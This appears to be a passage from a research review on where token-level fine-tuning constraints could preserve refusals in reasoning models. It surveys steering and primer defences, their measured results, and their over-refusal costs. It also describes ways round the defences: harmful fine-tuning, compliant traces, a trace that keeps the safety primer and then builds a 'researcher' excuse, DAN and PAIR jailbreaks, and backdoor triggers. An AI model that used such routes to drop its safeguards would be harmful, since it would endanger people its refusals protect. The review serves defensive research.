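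After the training, a probe could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy in both affected models. A second probe, trained to predict whether the model would refuse, no longer did better than always guessing the more common outcome. This may be because whether the model refused now depended more on what it wrote in its trace. The harmful answers were also concentrated among responses with extended reasoning, which fits that explanation.

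*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with chat models more broadly. Its most striking result is a fall in safety, measured as the share of harmful requests that failed, from 80% to 20%. This result comes only from distilled DeepSeek models, and for at least two of them the comparison can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The Llama-based model was made from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but compared with the chat version, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-based model was made from a mathematics model. The fall therefore combines the effect of distillation with earlier differences in safety. The same problem affects the two DeepSeek models among Yong and Bach's nine.

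The s1.1 models are better matched to their baselines, because their developers started from those same chat models. For these, Kini and colleagues report toxicity instead of refusals of harmful requests. When the system prompt prohibited toxic content, three s1.1 models had an average toxicity score of 40.9%, compared with 18.7% for the chat models they came from.

Kini and colleagues also estimated the KL divergence between reasoning and chat models with 1.5 billion parameters. They divide it into two parts:

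$$D(\text{trace and answer})=D(\text{trace})+\mathbb E_{\text{trace}}\big[D(\text{answer}\mid\text{trace})\big].$$

The second part can be small even when the first is large. On prompts designed to elicit toxic text, the total divergence was 474 nats for s1.1 and 357 for the distilled DeepSeek model. In the earlier example, 3.2 nats would be enough to raise compliance from 2% to 90%, and both totals are more than a hundred times that. But much of this divergence probably arises because the models now write a trace, and the published figures don't separate the trace's share from the answer's.

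Some of the loss of safety may come from writing a trace at all, since Ri and colleagues found that Qwen3 complied more often with reasoning on. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested four Qwen3 models with reasoning off and on in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. The table shows what percentage of the models' answers to harmful requests were unsafe.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
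|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.1 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.7 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.4 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.3 | 20.0 |

Reasoning raised the rate at every size, though the increase was not significant for the largest model. The increases are smaller than those Zhu, Zhao and colleagues measured after fine-tuning, which suggests that the training matters more than the presence of a trace. Latif and colleagues also compared the chat and reasoning versions of OLMo 3, which share a base model. On one test, the reasoning version gave unsafe answers 7.6% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the chat version. On another, the rates were 15.3% and 9.8%. The two versions had different training data and objectives, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

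### The missing test of a position-weighted defence

A search of research preprints found no test of constrained fine-tuning, or of any other defence that weights tokens by position, on a reasoning model under harmful fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues compared PACT with constrained fine-tuning in 2026, but only on four chat models. *TamperBench* tested seven other defences on Qwen3-8B, and none withstood all its attacks while keeping the model useful. But those defences prepare the model before the attacker trains it and don't constrain that training.

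A direct test would need only a small model and little data. Researchers could fine-tune Qwen3-8B on a few hundred harmful requests with traces and answers, constraining the opening of the trace in one run, the opening of the answer in another and neither in a third. Every run would need the same warm-up, so that any difference came from the constraint. Testing each version with reasoning on and off would show whether the constraint had protected the model's answers after a long trace.

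The nearest published experiment is the defence that Zhu, Zhao and colleagues developed for harmless reasoning training. It penalises changes in activations, not in token probabilities. They first found a safety direction $\hat s_\ell$ at each layer $\ell$ by comparing the model's activations for refusals and for compliant replies. During fine-tuning, they measured how far the activations had moved along it,

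$$d_\ell=(h_{\theta,\ell}-h_{\text{ref},\ell})\cdot\hat s_\ell,$$

where $h_{\theta,\ell}$ and $h_{\text{ref},\ell}$ are the activations of the fine-tuned and original models. They then added half the average of $d_\ell^2$ over a chosen set of layers to the training loss.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, penalising five layers reduced harmful answers from 25.3% to 11.3%, slightly below the rate before training. In the 3-billion-parameter model, penalising seven layers kept their activations almost unchanged along the safety direction, but later layers still shifted and safety did not recover. Extending the penalty to 14 layers brought harmful answers back to 10.0%. Fine-tuning had thus weakened safety through layers the penalty did not cover, and it might do the same through tokens that a constraint does not cover.

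The larger model also wrote extended traces less often under the penalty, so part of its recovered safety may have come from reasoning less. It did better on competition mathematics than after ordinary reasoning training but worse on graduate-level science questions, where its accuracy was 31.3%, compared with 35.7% after ordinary training and 33.3% before any reasoning training.

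## Where a constraint would have to sit in a reasoning model

To preserve refusals, a constraint has to cover positions where the reference model tends to refuse and where the fine-tuned model can't comply without diverging from the reference model. The first few tokens of a chat model's output usually meet both conditions, but no position in a reasoning model's output clearly does.

| Position of the constraint | What the reference model has read | What an attacker could still change |
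|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | The prompt | The trace and the answer |
| Trace opening | The prompt and a few tokens of trace | The rest of the trace and the answer |
| Whole trace | A growing part of the trace | Little, but a legitimate customer could change little too |
| End-of-thinking marker | The whole trace | The trace and the answer |
| Answer opening | The whole trace | The trace, and the answer after its first tokens |

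Several groups have made reasoning models safer by changing a few tokens or activations early in the trace. These experiments show where a small change can alter the outcome, but they did not test whether a constraint there would survive a fine-tuning attack.

### One token near the start of the trace

In *REACT*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) changed a model's activations at a single token of the trace, without changing its weights, and let it generate the rest as usual. They took 170 requests, each with one safe and one unsafe output, and used the average difference between the model's activations on the two as the direction of the change. They then adjusted this direction on 32 of the pairs so that adding it made safe traces more likely and unsafe ones less likely.

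In the main experiment, they added the direction once, at the third token of the Llama-based DeepSeek model's trace. A safety classifier judged the trace and the answer separately, and an output counted as fully safe only if both passed. The share of fully safe outputs rose from 29.1% to 82.1% on 273 StrongReject requests, and from 47.5% to 75.0% on 450 requests from the same source as the training requests.

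Nearly all of this gain came from changing one word. The model's traces on harmful requests usually begin "Okay, so I", and in one run the edit changed the fourth token from "I" to "the" in 94% of cases. To separate the effect of the word from that of the activations, the researchers substituted the new fourth token without editing anything else. Safe outputs rose by 49.6 percentage points, about 98% of the full edit's 50.7-point gain in the same experiment. When they edited the activations but kept the original fourth token, safe outputs fell by 0.2 points.

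This fits Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that the same model mostly complies when it takes on the task as its own in its first sentence. It tends to do that when the sentence continues with "I", but after "the" it can describe what the user wants instead.

The researchers also applied the same direction, at the same strength, to each of the first nine tokens.

| Token edited | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
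|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in fully safe outputs (points) | 7.8 | 55.2 | 49.5 | 45.4 | 27.5 | 39.0 | 8.3 | 10.9 | 12.2 |

The gain drops sharply after the sixth token. If each edit works by changing the next token, the choices that matter most are at tokens three to seven, and a five-token constraint would cover only the first three. Later tokens may matter more than they appear to in the table, because the researchers used a direction learned for the third token.

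The location of the sensitive stretch also depends on the trace's opening words. When the researchers forced the trace to begin "First, let me think.", the share of fully safe outputs rose from 28% to 78% without an edit, although the phrase doesn't mention safety. The best place for an edit was then the fourth token after the phrase, the tenth in the trace. An edit there gained only 7.6 points, partly because most outputs were already safe. Still, a constraint placed a fixed number of tokens from the start could miss the choice that matters in a model with a longer stock opening.

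A probe would be a poor guide to where a constraint should sit. Its AUROC for predicting an unsafe output rose from 0.71 at the third token to 0.75 at the fifth, while the effect of editing a token fell. To choose the position, a defender would have to edit tokens and generate the rest of the output, as these researchers did.

The large effects come from distilled DeepSeek models, where the same method raised the share of safe outputs from 20% to 59% on the 7-billion-parameter model and from 10% to 28% on a smaller one. On Qwen3-8B, whose outputs were already about 80% safe, the best single edit raised that share by 5.9 points in one run, and an edit at the fifth token lowered it by 4.8. Qwen3 had less room to improve, so this doesn't show that its early tokens are unimportant. An edit towards compliance would better test what an attacker could do there.

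Applying the edit to every request raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 5.3% to 10.7%. Using a simple classifier to apply it only to requests that looked harmful brought the rate back down to 5.4%. The harmless requests were ordinary instructions, so borderline requests might well be refused more often.

### A safety phrase at the start

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEPATH*, trained two distilled DeepSeek models to begin their traces with "Let's think about safety first" when a request is harmful. The training covers only this eight-token "safety primer", not the rest of the trace. Training the Llama-based model required only 40 harmful requests and 40 mathematics problems, and took a minute and a half.

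The table gives harmful outputs as percentages. DAN is a collection of jailbreak prompts that people shared online, and PAIR uses another model to rewrite a request repeatedly until it succeeds.

| Test | Qwen-based 7B, before | Qwen-based 7B, after | Llama-based 8B, before | Llama-based 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 49.2 | 10.4 | 37.3 | 0.0 |
| BeaverTails | 41.4 | 12.7 | 36.2 | 7.7 |
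| DAN | 79.0 | 8.3 | 82.7 | 5.7 |
| PAIR | 66.3 | 27.5 | 95.0 | 26.3 |
| Compliant sentence at the start of the trace | 26.2 | 18.6 | 18.1 | 8.6 |

The primer helps least when an attacker has already written a compliant sentence where the primer would have gone. That test is also weak, because it uses BeaverTails requests and the untrained models gave harmful output less often with the compliant sentence than without it.

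The trained model also wrote the primer later in its traces, although training had placed it only at the start. The Llama-based model used it an average of 1.7 times per StrongReject request and more than eight times per PAIR request, but only 0.2 times per mathematics problem. Some of the protection may come from these repetitions in the middle of the trace, which a constraint on the opening would not preserve.

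Blunter phrases reduced the model's usefulness more. Training it to begin with "I think it's a harmful request" reduced harmful output on BeaverTails to 2.7%, but also lowered its accuracy on a mathematics test from 90.4% to 47.6%. With the safety primer, accuracy was 84.0%. In one example from the paper, the model applies the phrase to a currency problem and refuses to solve it. Jeung and colleagues give no results on borderline harmless requests, but Ri and colleagues found that safety interventions of this kind mostly raise over-refusal.

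Inserting a phrase without any training also works better early than late. With the primer at the start, harmfulness on StrongReject was 30.4 points lower for the Qwen-based model and 18.1 points lower for the Llama-based one than with a similar phrase at the end. The two phrases differ in wording, which could explain part of the gap. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) kept the text the same and found that moving it from the start to the middle or end reduced refusals of unsafe requests by 10% to 20% on one benchmark. Placing the text early also made the model refuse more safe requests.

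*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeThink, a method that inserts a safety phrase only when a reasoning step appears unsafe. A safety classifier scores each step as the model writes it. If a step scores too low, SafeThink discards it, adds "Wait, think safely" and has the model write another. In tests with jailbreak attacks on reasoning models that take images as well as text, attack success fell from 63.3% to 5.7% on one model and from 69.1% to 5.7% on another. Averaged over five models, attack success was 44.0% with no defence, 31.8% with the SafePath primer inserted at the start, and 5.3% with SafeThink.

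Letting SafeThink act only in the first one to three reasoning steps was usually enough, but a step is much longer than a token. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues adapted the method for their tests, they allowed up to 256 tokens per step, so the first three steps could take up 768 tokens, far more than a five-token window.

The adapted version of SafeThink also did better than the single edit on the Llama-based DeepSeek model. It produced fully safe outputs on 88.0% of StrongReject requests, compared with 79.9% for the single edit, and the two refused harmless requests at about the same rate. The comparison is biased towards SafeThink because the classifier it uses also judged the outputs. SafeThink also needed more than 15,000 extra classifier calls for 3,669 requests, while the single edit needed none.

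### What a constraint on the trace opening would preserve

The opening of the reasoning trace therefore has the best experimental support of any short stretch of the output as a place for a constraint, at least in distilled models. But these interventions replace the model's usual opening with a safer one, whereas a constraint keeps whatever opening the reference model would have written.

In the Llama-based DeepSeek model, that opening is usually "Okay, so I". The fourth token is "I" in 95% of its traces on StrongReject requests, and most of those outputs are unsafe. If an attacker's training traces begin the same way, training can raise the probability of "I" only from about 0.95 to 1. With $\beta=2$, the weight on that token never falls below

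$$2\sigma\left(-2\ln\frac{1}{0.95}\right)\approx0.95,$$

so the constraint has almost no effect. The attacker can train the rest of the trace nearly as freely as without a defence.

A provider could first train a safer opening, as SafePath does, and use the resulting model as the reference. The strict part of the constraint would have to cover at least the primer's eight tokens. The constraint would then resist training traces that begin "Okay, so I", because the new reference model would rarely start that way on a harmful request.

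The constraint wouldn't stop an attacker who keeps the primer. A training trace could begin with "Let's think about safety first", then state that the user must be a researcher and go on to help. The reference model already assigns the primer high probability, so the constraint has no change to prevent there, and the excuse comes after the protected tokens. Hiding the primer from customers would make this attack harder to design, but the attacker could try other cautious openings.

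Models sometimes produce such traces even without an attack. In one example from Ghosal and colleagues, a model begins with the primer, notes that drug trafficking is a serious crime, and then lists steps for doing it securely. Fine-tuning would only have to make such continuations more common.

Constraining particular tokens instead of positions wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. In one chat model, Wang and colleagues' PACT protects "I" as a safety token, presumably because refusals begin "I cannot", but in the DeepSeek traces "I" usually leads towards compliance. A reasoning model would need a token list based on its own traces, and perhaps separate lists for the trace and the answer.

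### What the reference model does after a compliant trace

A constraint on the opening of the answer depends on how the reference model answers after reading the fine-tuned model's trace. Yang, Meier and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They took 100 harmful requests that the Llama-based DeepSeek model normally refuses and subtracted a refusal direction from the model's activations to push it towards compliance. They tested this steering with the original trace kept, with the trace removed, and with the model writing a new trace while steered. They also gave the new traces to the unsteered model.

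| Trace | Steering towards compliance | Requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Off | 0 |
| Original | On | 39 |
| None | On | 70 |
| Written under steering | On | 94 |
| Written under steering | Off | 48 |

The original traces helped the model refuse, since steering worked on 39% of requests when they were present and 70% when they were removed. The new traces made the model more likely to comply. With the new traces in place, the unmodified model complied with 48% of requests even without steering.

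That 48% is roughly what a perfect constraint on the answer opening would leave in place if an attack produced similar traces. The fine-tuned model would begin its answers exactly as the reference model does, and it would still comply about half the time. The constraint would prevent only the rise from 48% to 94%, which takes a divergence of at least

$$0.94\ln\frac{0.94}{0.48}+0.06\ln\frac{0.06}{0.52}\approx0.5\text{ nats}.$$

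The rise from 2% to 90% in the earlier example takes at least 3.2 nats. The attack would already have had most of its effect in the trace, where the constraint doesn't apply.

The 48% figure could be quite different under a real attack. The experiment used one model, 100 requests and traces produced by steering. Traces written specifically for an attack could be more persuasive, while those produced by fine-tuning on harmful answers alone might be less so. The classifier that labelled the answers agreed with human labels on 86% of a small sample, so the exact percentages are also uncertain.

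A constraint on the first tokens of the answer would be more useful when the trace still argues for refusing but the fine-tuned model complies anyway. The unmodified model refused every request after its original traces, so using it as the reference gives the constraint a reliable refusal to preserve. Steering made the model comply in 39% of these cases, and if fine-tuning caused a similar change, a constraint should be able to prevent much of it.

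A better reference model could also help with compliant traces. A provider could give it recovery training and also have it answer with an empty trace, so that it never reads the attacker's reasoning. Jeung and colleagues found that closing the trace before the model had written anything cut the Llama-based model's harmfulness on StrongReject from 37.3% to 0.4%.

A provider could use the answer the model would give without thinking as the target for the opening of the fine-tuned model's answer, although no published experiment appears to have tried this. It would probably cause some over-refusal, because the penalty would pull the answer to a borderline request back towards that target even when the reasoning in the trace correctly shows that the user's purpose is harmless.

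### The fixed tokens on either side of the trace

Constraining the end-of-thinking marker would do little to constrain the answer, even though the marker comes just before it. The marker's tokens are always the same, so once it has begun, both models give its remaining tokens a probability close to 1, and the KL divergence is close to zero whatever answer follows. Constraining the marker's first token would limit changes to when the model stops reasoning, but wouldn't affect what it had concluded.

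A penalty on activations could do more, since activations at the marker can differ even when the next token is certain. It would still compare the fine-tuned model with a reference model that has read the same trace. In less safe models, Yin and colleagues saw the refusal score drop at the marker without any attack, so matching the reference model's activations could preserve that drop. The penalty might preserve more of the refusal score in safer models.

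At the end of the prompt, the reference model has processed none of the attacker's reasoning. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes a training method for this position. A classifier extracts the decision to refuse or comply from a safe model, such as the same reasoning model with its trace switched off. The method then trains the reasoning model's internal activations to encode that decision before the trace begins. In the paper's tests, the model's safety improved substantially, with little loss of reasoning ability.

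Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also tried their single edit at the end of the prompt. With the classifier deciding when to apply it, 71.3% of StrongReject outputs were fully safe, compared with 82.1% for the edit at the third token of the trace. Activations before the trace can therefore strongly affect whether the output is safe.

Preserving the model's normal activations on the prompt doesn't guarantee a refusal, however. When Yang, Meier and colleagues switched steering off, which restored those activations, the model still complied with 48% of requests after the compliant traces. A constraint at the end of the prompt would make such traces less likely at first, but an attacker could train the model to write them anyway.

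Fixed tokens may be more useful for checking a model while it runs. In Any-Depth Alignment, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues pause the output at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, make a separate copy of the text, and end the copy with the tokens that normally open the model's turn. A probe reads the activations at those tokens and stops the output if it detects harm. The probe worked almost perfectly after up to 2,500 tokens of harmful text, including on a distilled DeepSeek model. A version that waited for the model to refuse did worse on DeepSeek.

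The researchers report that the method still works after both harmless and adversarial fine-tuning, which makes it one of the few defences here with such evidence. But the harmful text in the depth tests came from a fine-tuned GPT model's answers, and a trace that slowly builds an excuse may be harder to detect. The check doesn't constrain training, so a provider that hosts the fine-tuned model can run it without limiting what customers teach the model. It offers no protection once someone has the weights and runs them elsewhere.

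### A penalty at every position

Constraining the whole trace would cover the decision wherever the model makes it, but many customers want to change the trace. Someone who fine-tunes a reasoning model on mathematics or law, for example, wants it to take steps it would not have taken before.

The constraint can't distinguish a useful new step from a harmful one, because both consist of tokens to which the reference model assigns low probability. Suppose the reference model gives the first token of a useful step a probability of 0.01. With $\beta=2$, the weight on training that token has fallen to 0.1 by the time its probability reaches 0.04, so the model learns the step very slowly, if at all. Applying $\beta=2$ to every token nearly eliminated Llama-2-7B-Chat's mathematics ability in experiments by Qi and colleagues, where responses were far shorter than most reasoning traces.

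A looser limit on each token would allow more learning, but small changes could then add up to complete compliance over a long trace.

A provider could avoid some of this conflict by applying the penalty to its own harmful requests instead of the customer's data, as Tian and colleagues do for the first token of a chat model's response. The reference model would write complete outputs for these requests, including traces, and the penalty would limit the total divergence along them. If the reference model complies with a share $q$ of the requests and the fine-tuned model with a share $p$, the total is at least

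$$q\ln\frac qp+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

With $q=0.02$, limiting the total to 0.1 nats keeps $p$ below about 15% regardless of trace length, which is the main advantage of limiting the total instead of each token. The customer's own examples could still change the model's reasoning on other subjects.

A limit of 0.1 nats would be hard to meet. Over 3,000 tokens, it averages about 0.00003 nats per token, so traces on harmful requests could not include even harmless changes in style. A limit of 1 nat would be easier to meet, but would allow compliance to rise to about 67%.

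The guarantee also covers only the requests that the provider includes. Fine-tuning might still remove refusals on others, and the penalty would miss a backdoor unless the provider happened to include its trigger. Processing full traces at every update would take much more compute than Tian and colleagues' eight first-token comparisons. No published experiment appears to have tested such a penalty on a reasoning model, so it isn't clear whether one could withstand an attack and still let the model learn what customers pay for.
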